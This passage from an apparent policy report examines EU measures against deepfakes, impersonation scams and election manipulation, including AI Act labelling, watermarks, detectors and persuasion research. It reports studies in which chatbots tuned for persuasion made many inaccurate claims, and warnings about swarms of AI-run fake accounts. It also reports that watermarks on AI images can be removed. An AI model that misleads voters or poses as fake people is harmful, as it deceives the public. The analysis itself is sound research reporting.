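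The reply is reasonable about the heading of the statute, but it does not answer the objections about filtering and labels. Denmark also does not need copyright law to make platforms act, because the DSA covers all illegal content. A personality right, which COMMUNIA prefers, would work just as well and avoid the dispute over what counts as a work. World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* (2026) describes the October bill as granting automatic intellectual property rights, which suggests the government has kept its original approach.

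Denmark promoted its idea to other member states while it chaired the Council in the second half of 2025, according to EPRS. The Commission does not appear to have proposed an EU-wide right since then. Its criticism of the Danish draft suggests it would be unlikely to base such a right on copyright. Personality rights would be a more natural basis, but they differ between member states, and governments would have to agree on how far satire may go.

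Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, has turned to existing trademark law to curb the misuse of her identity. Experts told World IP Review that a trademark may give only narrow protection against AI-made content. Trademarks mainly protect signs that businesses use in trade, so one might help Meloni against a fake advert but probably not against a fake speech.

### Fraud with a borrowed face

In February 2025, fraudsters phoned wealthy Italians using what sounded like the voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost €1 million, which police later froze in an account in the Netherlands. The scam relied more on Crosetto's authority than on his appearance, and it did not use a social media platform.

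Most people are more likely to encounter this kind of fraud in an advert. A typical advert shows a politician or television presenter recommending an investment, and links to a website where the victim leaves a phone number. A supposed adviser then calls and talks the victim into a series of transfers. The website may show fake profits to encourage larger payments.

The platform earns money from such an advert whether or not anyone falls for it. According to internal documents that Reuters disclosed in November 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day. Meta barred an advertiser only if its systems put the likelihood of fraud at 95% or more. It charged other suspicious advertisers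 higher prices, which it described as a deterrent.

Suppose Meta's systems rate 100 advertisers as 80% likely to be fraudulent. If the estimate is right, 80 of them are fraudsters, and all 100 can keep advertising if they pay a higher price. If Meta lowered its threshold for banning advertisers to 80%, it would stop the 80 fraudsters but also shut out 20 honest businesses. A platform has good reason to worry about those 20, but it could ask all 100 for proof of identity, which most honest businesses could provide.

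Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's approach. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it included many legitimate adverts, but gave no corrected figure. He said that users' reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million such adverts in 2025. Outsiders cannot check the estimate or the improvement, and reports can also fall because users have given up reporting them.

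According to the documents, Meta earned about $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts with a higher legal risk, including adverts that falsely used a brand or public figure. It expected penalties of up to $1 billion, so a company that looked only at money would have little reason to remove the adverts faster. The maximum fine under the DSA, almost $10 billion at 6% of Meta's 2024 revenue, would give it a reason to do so, but only if the Commission seemed likely to impose it.

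Victims' losses are harder to measure. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion a year earlier. This total includes frauds that involve no impersonation, such as those using stolen card details. It also leaves out frauds that victims never report, perhaps because they are ashamed of being deceived.

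### Who bears the loss under the new payment rules

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation is its most direct response to this kind of fraud. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council reached a deal on it in November 2025. The regulation covers banks, other payment providers and, in some cases, online platforms, according to the Parliament's *Payment services deal*.

Banks will have to share information about fraud with one another. They must also check that the recipient's name matches the account number before making a transfer, as they already do for instant payments in euros, according to Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation*. This check exposes a fraudster who claims to run a national investment fund but gives a private person's account, though not one who has registered a company under a convincing name and opened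 an account for it. A bank without suitable measures against fraud must cover its customer's losses, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

The regulation requires banks to refund the whole amount in cases of spoofing, where a fraudster poses as the customer's own bank, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and informs the bank. Under existing rules, banks often refuse these refunds because the customer approved the payment.

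Under these rules, a platform is liable to a bank that has refunded a customer if the platform was told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The platform does not have to refund victims itself, and it bears no loss for a scam that nobody reported to it. Banks therefore have an incentive to search for fake adverts and report them, because each report may let them recover money later.

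| Scam in which a customer loses €8,000 | Does the bank refund the customer? | Can the bank recover the money from a platform? |
|---|---|---|
| A caller poses as an employee of the customer's bank | Yes, after a report to the police and the bank | No, because no platform carried the scam |
| A fake page of the bank, already reported to the platform, leads to the same call | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes, if the platform had left the page online |
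| A deepfake of a minister recommends a false investment | Not automatically, but yes if the bank neglected its duties against fraud | Only if the bank has refunded the customer and the platform ignored a report |

A victim who loses €8,000 to a deepfake of a minister thus has weaker protection than one who loses the same sum to a telephone caller posing as their bank, because the spoofing rule applies only when the fraudster imitates a payment provider. The distinction has some logic. Banks can teach their customers how they communicate and can secure their own telephone numbers, but they cannot control how fraudsters use a minister's face.

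A rule on advertising may help more in such cases. Finextra reported that very large platforms and search engines may advertise financial services to consumers in a member state only if the provider is authorised there. An advert for an invented investment fund should therefore fail the authorisation check before anyone sees it. Some fraudsters will try to get round the rule by hijacking a licensed firm's account or disguising the advert as a news story. The rule also does not cover adverts for fake medicines or unpaid posts.

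None of this applies yet. Negotiators settled the final compromise text in April 2026 and planned for the Parliament to approve it at second reading (Huertas, Schwerdtfeger and Schmidt, 2026, *The PSR and PSD3 move forward*). The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The regulation will apply in stages between 18 and 21 months after its publication (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Ue*). If the EU publishes it in January 2027, the rules will apply between July and October 2028, about five years after the Commission proposed them and several months after Cyprus's presidential election.

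### A right, a deadline or a check on advertisers

The eight states could ask for an EU-wide version of the Danish right. It would help most where a fake is harmful without being defamatory, sexual or commercial, as in the example of Stampe's video. It would also give platforms one definition to apply and allow a Cypriot politician to have a video removed throughout the EU. It would do less against fraud, because the right would belong to the minister shown in the advert rather than to the person about to transfer money. The fraudster may also have bought several more adverts by the time the minister's office has reported one.

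A fixed deadline for removal would address the delay. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* describes an American example, the 48-hour limit for intimate images. But 48 hours is more than a quarter of the time between the two rounds of a Cypriot presidential election. A shorter deadline would give platforms even less time to distinguish deception from satire, and many would remove whatever a campaign complained about. A strict deadline is easier to justify for paid adverts and for accounts that pose as a named person or bank, because satire is a less common defence in those cases.

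Identity checks on advertisers look like the most useful addition. Platforms can carry them out before an advert appears, without having to decide whether a video is parody. The DSA already obliges online marketplaces to verify their traders, but it has no equivalent duty for advertisers in general, and the payment rules add one only for financial services. Checking all advertisers would also have made it harder to run the anonymous political adverts that appeared before Cyprus's parliamentary election in May 2026.

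Such checks would put some burden on small businesses, and platforms would have to store more identity documents, which criminals could steal. Fraudsters could still pay other people to register for them. The checks would also not have stopped the call to Moratti or the video of Stampe, since neither required a paid advert. For cases like Stampe's, the eight states would still need the right that Denmark is trying to create.

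## Labels for AI-made content: Article 50 of the AI Act

Anyone who publishes a realistic fake video of a politician may have to disclose that AI made it, though EU law does not generally forbid such videos. This duty is in Article 50 of the AI Act, which also has rules on chatbots and on machine-readable marks in AI-made content. Most of the article has applied since 2 August 2026, so new demands on AI abuse or impersonation have to take its existing requirements into account.

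### Who must do what

Article 50 places some duties on providers of AI systems and others on deployers, who use the systems professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

Providers must design chatbots so that people learn by the start of a conversation that they are dealing with AI. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the program an "assistant". Providers may leave out the notice if it is obvious that people are talking to AI, but this exception is narrow under the guidelines. A coding tool for professional developers may qualify, while a chatbot on a public website normally does not. The duty also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks such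 as making bookings or sending emails, and AI-run accounts that interact with people on social networks. The duty would do little about fake accounts like those in Romania, which mainly liked and shared videos without talking to anyone.

Providers must also mark AI-made text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, and give people a way to detect the marks. Standard editing is exempt, as are changes that don't substantially alter the original. Providers need not mark the result when a tool removes red eyes from a photograph or translates a text, but they must when it removes a person from a photograph. The duty applies to providers of open-source systems, but not to those who publish only an open-source model rather than a complete AI system.

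Deployers must label deepfakes in a way people can see or hear without special tools, so the provider's invisible mark is not enough. This applies even if they did not mean to deceive anyone. According to the European Commission, it also applies if the person shown does not exist but plausibly could. An AI-made author photograph like Emily Thompson's would therefore probably need a label if a company published it today.

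Deployers must also disclose AI-made text that informs the public about matters such as politics or health. They are exempt if someone takes editorial responsibility for the text and a competent person has reviewed its substance, which requires more than running a spellchecker.

The table applies the deepfake rule to one fake video of a minister.

| Who makes or spreads the video | Must they label it under Article 50? |
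|---|---|
| A political party's staff | Yes |
| An agency that decides by itself to use AI in a party's advert | Yes, but the party need not |
| A satirical television programme | Yes, but in a way that does not spoil the joke |
| A company outside the EU that aims the video at EU voters | Yes |
| A private person acting on their own | No |
| A platform that only hosts the video | No |

The exemption for private persons is the largest gap for the eight states. The guidelines expressly exempt individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. The exemption doesn't cover influencers who regularly earn money from such posts or people acting on a party's behalf, but an authority would first have to identify them. The provider of the AI tool must mark the deepfake whether or not the person who made it is exempt.

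The exemption for platforms matters less because very large platforms have duties under the DSA. The measures they may choose from under Article 35 include prominent labels on deceptive images, audio and video, whether or not the content was made with AI.

Police and other authorities may use unlabelled deepfakes when the law authorises it for investigating crime. Article 50 also requires that people be told when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by physical characteristics, but this requirement has little to do with the eight states' demands.

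### Dates, fines and supervision

The AI omnibus gave providers extra time for one duty, marking AI output. They had until 2 December to start marking the output of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, but had to mark the output of newer systems from the start, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explained. Nobody has to go back and label deepfakes made before August. The rule for text is different. An article written by AI in July and published in September needs a label unless an editor has reviewed it.

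The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Smaller companies get the same relief as under the ban on sexual deepfakes. A company with an annual turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, less than half the maximum under that ban.

National authorities and the AI Office supervise these duties too, and anyone who suspects a breach may complain to them. Poland's new AI authority, described as the first of its kind in the EU to be fully set up, began work on 28 October, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The Chinese news site also noted that common technical standards for marking are still unfinished. Companies therefore face fines before they know exactly how authorities will assess their marking.

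### The code of practice

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap by setting out what providers and deployers can do to meet their duties. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed it, according to the European Commission (2026). The part for providers had 103 signatories and the part for deployers had 219, so 56 organisations had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among those that signed the part for providers.

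Providers who sign must normally use two kinds of mark together, because no single technique is good enough. They must also offer a free detector, although small providers may charge heavy users if the detector is expensive to run. Fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and authorities always have free access.

Deployers who sign must put the letters "AI" on a deepfake where people will notice them without clicking, for example in the top right corner. The EU offers a free icon for this. A video needs the label at the beginning and again after interruptions such as advertising breaks. An audio deepfake normally needs a short spoken notice at the start.

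Signing the code makes supervision more predictable but does not prove that a company obeys the law. Companies that don't sign should compare their own measures with the code and can expect more questions from the authorities. Slaughter and May (2026), another law firm, noted that the first draft placed firm obligations on companies that publish AI models separately from complete systems, while the final version only encourages them to build in marks. A campaign that wants unmarked videos can look for a model whose developer has not done so.

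### Signed statements inside a file

One of the two marks is digitally signed metadata, which is stored in the file and states its origin. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, says that only the open industry standard C2PA meets the code's criteria for this metadata.

1. An image generator writes into the file that AI made the picture, and usually when.
2. It calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs this code with a secret key.
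3. A viewer's software uses a matching public key to check who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since.

Such a signature is extremely hard to forge without the secret key, but the signed statement can easily be lost. A screenshot copies the picture without the statement, and a platform may delete metadata when it compresses an upload. The code only encourages platforms to keep the metadata. A picture without a statement may therefore be a real photograph or a deepfake that has passed through a messaging app. Even a valid signature shows only who signed the file, not whether the scene is genuine or the caption accurate.

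### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. In a picture, the generator slightly changes many pixels in a way that people cannot see but a detector can recognise. Google calls its version SynthID. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies Google works with in this field.

A text watermark has to affect the choice of words, because text has no pixels to alter. Suppose a secret key divides a language model's vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model slightly prefers words from one half. In ordinary text, about 50% of the words will come from the preferred half. The probability that at least 140 of 200 words in ordinary text do is below one in ten million. For at least 14 of 20 words, which is also a 70% share, the probability is about 6%.

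This is why the code exempts text under 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), or about 150 words according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). An invented quotation from a politician easily fits within that limit. Even for longer text, providers may restrict the detector to experts because it can give misleading results.

Some writers worry about how watermarks affect style. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that experts had rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

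The code requires watermarks and their detectors to withstand ordinary changes such as compression, cropping and filming a screen, as far as this is technically feasible. Deliberate removal is harder to withstand. In a competition at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference, teams tried to remove invisible watermarks from images without visibly damaging them. Fahad Shamshad and colleagues reported in 2025 that their winning entry removed 95.7% of the marks. They were specialists, and the result does not apply to every commercial watermark, but it shows that a missing watermark is weak evidence that a picture is real.

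Copying a watermark onto a genuine recording may do more damage in an election than removing one from AI-made content, because it could make the recording look artificial and help a politician deny what it shows. The code therefore directs providers to test for both.

Another weakness is that each watermark needs its own detector, so a journalist who doesn't know which tool made a video may have to try many detectors. Providers who signed the code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They can build a shared detector, agree on a common way to send queries, or add a public signpost to each file that shows which detector to use. Companies that have not signed the code are not bound by this deadline.

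### Detectors that guess

Classifiers look for traces of AI in content that carries no mark. Developers train them on many real and artificial examples until they can estimate whether a new file is real or artificial. The tools that Fact Check Cyprus used on the videogate recording work this way. Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider the technique mature enough to meet the AI Act's requirements and made it optional.

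The main difficulty is that classifiers learn from past fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, published in 2025 by Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues, tested detectors on material that had circulated online in 2024, including 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates fakes from real material, leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Detectors and generators have both changed since, so the exact figures are out of date, but developers still have to retrain classifiers whenever new generators appear.

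Even a good deepfake detector wrongly flags many videos when most uploads are real. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 videos, of which 10,000 (1%) are deepfakes. If its detector catches 95% of the deepfakes and wrongly flags 2% of the real videos, it flags 9,500 deepfakes and 19,800 real videos. Only about 32% of the flagged videos are deepfakes. The table shows how much this share depends on the circumstances.

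| Deepfakes among uploads | Real videos wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged videos that are deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 20,930 | 5% |
| 1% | 2% | 29,300 | 32% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10,490 | 91% |
| 10% | 2% | 113,000 | 84% |

A platform that automatically labelled all 29,300 videos as fake would mislabel two honest users' videos for every deepfake it caught. If it sent them to human reviewers instead, the reviewers would have 97% fewer videos to check than if they watched everything. Classifiers are therefore more useful for choosing which videos people should examine than for removing videos or labelling them as fake.

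### What people notice and believe

Human reviewers need more than a quick look, because most people are poor at spotting deepfakes. In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, people correctly judged whether material was real or fake 55.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. They did best with audio, at 62%, and worst with text, at 52%. Training and technical help raised the average to about 65%. Most of these experiments used fakes that were less convincing than today's, so the results may overstate how well people can spot current ones.

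This is a good argument for labels, but people can misunderstand them. In a 2024 article, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi described two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants true and false headlines, some written by people and some by AI, and varied the labels. The label "AI-generated" made people think a headline was less accurate and made them less willing to share it, even when it was true or written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false".

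A label under Article 50 may therefore cast doubt on an accurate video and do too little to counter a false one. It also gives honest campaigns a reason to avoid AI or hide that they used it, because disclosing it makes them less credible. But the experiment tested headlines, and people may respond differently to videos.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky describe three experiments in which several hundred participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some were warned that the video was fake, but many of them still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including people who believed the warning. A voter may likewise remember a candidate's fake confession better than the small "AI" label in the corner.

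### Why a malicious actor may ignore the label

A person who wants to deceive voters has an obvious reason not to label a deepfake. Foreign intelligence services already hide behind front companies and false names, so a fine of €15 million will hardly deter them. Slaughter and May point out that if someone removes the marks from a video and spreads it, it may be unclear whether the maker of the tool, the user or the platform is responsible.

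The duty on providers is more useful here because it does not depend on the user's honesty. Many people who make abusive content use the easiest tool available, as the Grok scandal showed, and lack the skill or patience to remove two kinds of mark, so platforms and fact-checkers could identify their videos quickly. A determined group would still evade detection, and a deceptively edited recording of real people would not need an AI mark.

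Defenders of labels also reply that the same technology can authenticate honest material. A candidate's team could digitally sign every official video, and newspapers could sign their photographs. If a fake official video appeared between the two rounds of Cyprus's presidential election, journalists could check within minutes whether it had the candidate's signature. This would work best against impersonation, because a forger can copy a face and a logo but not the secret key needed to sign.

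It would work less well for leaks and secret recordings. The videogate footage was real, but no official signature would have confirmed that. If voters learned to distrust anything unsigned, politicians could more easily dismiss an embarrassing recording, and witnesses with old phones would have trouble proving what they had filmed. Signatures that contain identifying details can also endanger the person filming. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, warned that the draft code did not say clearly enough what counts as personal data in signed metadata.

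Article 50 does not oblige anyone to sign genuine recordings, so this benefit depends on voluntary use. Governments and parties could start signing their own videos without a new EU law. The eight states could also ask for a duty on very large platforms to preserve and display the marks that providers must now add. Without that duty, a company can mark a video correctly and viewers may still never see the mark.

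## Elections: the Commission's draft guidelines and the evidence on persuasion

The Commission may soon recommend that very large platforms and search engines label deepfakes clearly and keep the labels on when users share them. Its draft election guidelines, published on 10 November 2026, would not make keeping the labels a fixed duty. The draft touches on all three of the eight states' demands. Both the draft and the non-paper are based on the assumption that online manipulation can affect elections. Recent experiments show that AI can change political opinions, but there is much less evidence that it has changed the result of an election.

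### What the draft would change

The first version of the guidelines dates from spring 2024, shortly before the last European Parliament elections. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) already had a chapter on generative AI. Under the guidelines, providers of services that people can use to create AI content should make that content detectable, for example with watermarks, and test their systems for election-related misuse before release. The systems' answers about voting should rely on official sources as far as possible. Providers of services that people can use to spread AI content should label deepfakes and reduce the reach of false AI content about the electoral process, such as invented irregularities.

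The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* lists among its updates labels that stay on content when it is shared, but the Commission had already recommended them in 2024. The more important addition on AI is that platforms should quickly remove illegal deepfakes of candidates. Lawful deepfakes are not covered, as the Commission stresses that the guidelines are content-neutral and do not ask anyone to delete lawful content. In a country without a law like the one Denmark is planning, a fake video of a candidate endorsing a policy she opposes may well be legal, so a label would remain the main remedy.

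In 2024 the Commission recommended that platforms assess their recommender systems "regularly" and let outsiders test them for weaknesses. Under the draft, platforms should test their algorithms for manipulation before every national election and examine suspicious trends before they go viral. They should also record all changes to their recommender systems in the six months before a vote.

Such a record could help settle suspicions that outsiders cannot check. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that Britain's Electoral Commission detected signs of "algorithmic bias" in at least one UK election. This kind of interference would probably require the platform's involvement. An investigator with a complete record could see whether engineers had changed the ranking at the relevant time, but not whether fake accounts had exploited an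 unchanged algorithm, which is what the Romanian intelligence services described.

Under the draft, platforms should also counter foreign manipulation by detecting coordinated fake accounts early and dismantling the networks behind them. All candidates should get direct channels, on the same terms, for reporting threats, harassment and impersonation.

| Stage | 2024 guidelines | Main additions in the draft |
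|---|---|---|
| Before the vote | A team with local knowledge; measures in place one to six months ahead; a tested plan for incidents | A manipulation test of the algorithm before every national election; a record of changes over six months |
| During the campaign | Official voting information; fast responses to incidents; contact with authorities and fact-checkers | Early checks on suspicious trends; channels for candidates; fast removal of illegal deepfakes of them |
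| After the vote | Measures continue for at least a month; an internal review with a public version | A report to the Commission and national authorities within 30 days, also with a public version |

The 30-day deadline would make the last step, the review, much more useful. The 2024 guidelines list what a review should contain, including how quickly the platform responded to reports and how many people saw the content it acted on, but they set no deadline, and the Commission sees the review only if it asks for it. Independent assessments can take much longer than 30 days. EDMO Ireland's *New report examines if tech companies acted to protect Ireland's 2025 presidential* (2026) announced one in August 2026, ten months after the vote.

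Thirty days is still too long to wait when a result is disputed, since Romania's court annulled the 2024 election 12 days after the first round. In such cases the Commission would have to use its existing power to demand data during the campaign.

### How binding the guidelines are, and when they could apply

A platform that departs from the 2024 guidelines must prove that its own measures are equally effective, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, part of the Council of Europe. If the Commission doubts this, it can demand more information or open proceedings. It would then have to show a breach of the DSA itself, because it cannot fine a platform merely for disregarding a recommendation.

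This makes precise recommendations more useful than vague ones. If a platform keeps no record of its algorithm changes, that is easy to establish, and the platform would have trouble naming an equally good substitute. Whether a removal was "fast" is more open to argument, because the Commission's summary of the draft gives no number of hours.

Governments had been pressing for the update for months. *Macron calls for urgent update of EU digital rules guidance* (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, wrote to the Commission's president in March 2026 asking for an urgent revision with stricter controls on algorithms and a stronger role for member states. The European Council then also called for a swift revision, so at least part of what the eight states want already had the support of EU leaders.

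The consultation lasted 14 days, about half as long as the one in early 2024. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national DSA authorities, said after a meeting on 19 November that it expected the Commission to adopt the guidelines before the end of the year. EU DisinfoLab was still waiting for them on 2 December.

Even that would be late for some elections. Spain voted on 29 November under the 2024 guidelines. France elects a president in April 2027, so the six-month period in which platforms should record changes to their algorithms began in October 2026, before the draft was public. Platforms that didn't start keeping records then would struggle to reconstruct them in January.

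### The Democracy Shield and political advertising

The guidelines are part of the European Democracy Shield of November 2025, which is a plan and not a law. The Shield also includes support for fact-checkers, media literacy projects and a protocol for coordinating responses to major incidents on platforms. A year later, the European Board for Digital Services was still discussing how to develop that protocol.

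The Shield's best-known element is the European Centre for Democratic Resilience, through which the EU and its members are supposed to share warnings and expertise about foreign manipulation. Member states take part voluntarily. The Centre could help a small country like Cyprus recognise a campaign that another government has already seen, but it cannot order a platform to act or make a reluctant government share intelligence.

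On 15 September 2026 the European Parliament voted by 420 to 220, with 26 abstentions, for a report that calls for a binding law to establish the Centre, with its own budget and the participation of all member states (Πίπης, 2026, in *EE*). Members also want platforms to respond faster to election interference and bot campaigns. The vote put political pressure on the Commission, which would still have to propose the law.

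The regulation on political advertising is already binding, and most of its rules have applied since October 2025. A political advert must disclose its sponsor, its cost and the election it concerns. Advertisers need a person's explicit consent to use their personal data for targeting, and may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or ethnic origin.

Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU because they considered it too difficult to offer under these rules. This reduced the supply of targeted political adverts but gave campaigns a reason to rely on unpaid posts and influencers, and voters learn less about these than about adverts. The platforms still have to find political adverts that advertisers disguise as something else. The 2024 guidelines already advise platforms that ban political adverts to have a way of enforcing the ban.

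Governments have begun to react to the shift towards influencers. EU DisinfoLab reports that France's media regulator, Arcom, will require leading creators on YouTube and other social media to follow the same pluralism rules as television and radio during the 2027 presidential campaign. The Commission has so far concentrated on making the advertising rules easier to follow. Its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) describes a meeting on 4 November at which Commissioner McGrath discussed the first experiences with the regulation, with the aim of making it clearer and simplifying compliance.

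### What Parliament asked for in November

On 12 November, the day before the leaders met in Dublin, the Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and the EU's institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). MEPs want to systematically assess the risks and opportunities of AI for democracy. They also propose an "AI observatory" within the Parliament's administration that would operate without additional funding, evaluating AI laws and studying AI's effect on democratic processes.

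Two of their demands closely resemble those of the eight states. According to EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026), the Parliament wants new rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to protect personal identity and likeness and guarantee algorithmic transparency. A right in the Charter would rank above ordinary EU law. But the Charter has the same status as the EU treaties, so changing it would in practice require all 27 states to agree, and the negotiations would take years.

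The resolution also calls for reforming European electoral law. That law covers elections to the European Parliament, which are next held in 2029, but not national elections such as those in France, Poland or Cyprus. Any change needs unanimity in the Council and approval in every member state. For governments worried about elections in 2027, the resolution is more useful as evidence of a majority in the Parliament than as a plan.

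### What the persuasion experiments found

Two large studies published on 4 December 2025 tested whether conversations with chatbots change political opinions. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and colleagues recruited 76,977 people in Britain, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had not had a persuasive conversation.

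The researchers studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. Additional training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions by up to 27%. The most successful instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point, which is surprising because much of the public concern about political AI is about messages that exploit a person's particular weaknesses.

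The most persuasive combination of settings moved participants by almost 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by about 26. In a separate comparison, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The study assessed more than 466,000 claims made by the models and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive setup, almost a third of the claims were inaccurate. This would not deter a malicious operator, and a voter would have trouble checking two dozen claims in the middle of a conversation.

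The second study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, appeared in Nature. Shortly before real elections, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek, Benjamin Lewis and colleagues assigned participants to a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates.

| Country and election | Participants | Shift among the other side's supporters, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris; 1.5 points towards Donald Trump |
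| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

The American effects may have been smaller because most people there had already heard a lot about both candidates. Even so, the shift towards Harris was roughly four times the effect of video adverts tested in earlier presidential campaigns. In Poland, the only EU member state in either study, a chatbot barred from using facts was much less persuasive. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

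Both studies show that AI can persuade people who converse with it, but not how many voters would talk to a malicious chatbot. The participants were paid and had agreed to discuss politics. Outside an experiment, a supporter of one candidate can close the window as soon as the chatbot praises the other. But the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

Some voters ask chatbots about politics on their own. In a survey of 2,499 people by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, about 13% of eligible British voters had used AI to find political information in the week before the 2024 election. In the experiments that followed, talking to ordinary chatbots improved people's knowledge by roughly as much as searching the internet did. The danger would come from an operator who secretly adjusted a popular chatbot or disguised chatbots as other voters.

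The EU's rules for such systems are incomplete. The election guidelines apply only to very large services, so they would not cover a new persuasion chatbot on its own website. The AI Act classifies systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, but the AI omnibus postponed the rules for these systems until December 2027. They will take effect after the elections in France and Poland, and only two months before Cyprus's.

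### Newer work on feeds and fake crowds

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in Nature in February 2026 by Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and a colleague, reports an experiment on another way of influencing voters. For seven weeks in 2023, almost 5,000 American users of X saw either posts in chronological order or a feed selected by X's algorithm. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one adopted more conservative views on several current issues but did not change which party they identified with.

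Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction, apparently in part because people kept following the conservative activists it had led them to follow. If that also applies in Europe, the option of a feed without profiling, which the DSA guarantees, may do little to reverse the effect on people who have used the ordinary feed for years. The study supports the eight states' interest in recommender systems better than their concern about malicious actors, because the feed had this effect without anyone needing to manipulate it.

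In January, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha, Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues warned in the Science article *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* of "swarms", groups of AI-controlled accounts that coordinate with one another, adapt to the people they talk to and keep up consistent identities over time. A swarm could make an unusual opinion look popular. The article argues that this danger is coming but does not measure it. It does show how an operator might get around the main limitation of the persuasion experiments, since people who would never open a campaign's chatbot might talk to a fake neighbour.

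### From exposure to a changed result

Voters are exposed to material when they see or hear it, and persuaded when it changes what they think or do. Changing an election result requires persuading enough voters, in the right place, to overcome the winner's lead. View counts measure only exposure, and measure it badly if some of the views come from fake accounts.

Suppose a million people vote and a campaign reaches 5% of them, or 50,000. If three in every 100 of those, or 1,500 people, switch from candidate A to candidate B, B's share of the total vote rises by 0.15 percentage points and A's falls by the same amount. The gap between them changes by 0.3 points, which matters only in a very close race.

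This example overstates the manipulator's influence in one respect, because a three-point move on a 100-point scale does not mean that three people in 100 change their vote. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 23 will almost certainly still vote for the other candidate.

The table applies the same rate of three in 100 to recent European elections. It shows the share of all voters a campaign would have had to reach to reverse the order of the top two candidates or parties or, in Romania, of the two competing for second place.

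| Election | Gap in percentage points | Voters who would have had to switch | Voters a campaign would have had to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania 2024, second place in the first round | 0.03 | 0.015% | 0.5% |
| Poland 2025, second round | 1.8 | 0.9% | 30% |
| Cyprus 2023, second round | 3.9 | 2% | 66% |
| Slovakia 2023, parliamentary election | 5 | 2.5% | 83% |
| Ireland 2025, presidential election | 34 | 17% | Not possible |

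If only 40% of the effect remains after a month, a campaign that stopped a month before the Polish vote would have had to reach about three-quarters of the voters instead of 30%. Manipulators therefore have good reason to wait until the last days before a vote, when fact-checkers and platforms also have the least time to respond.

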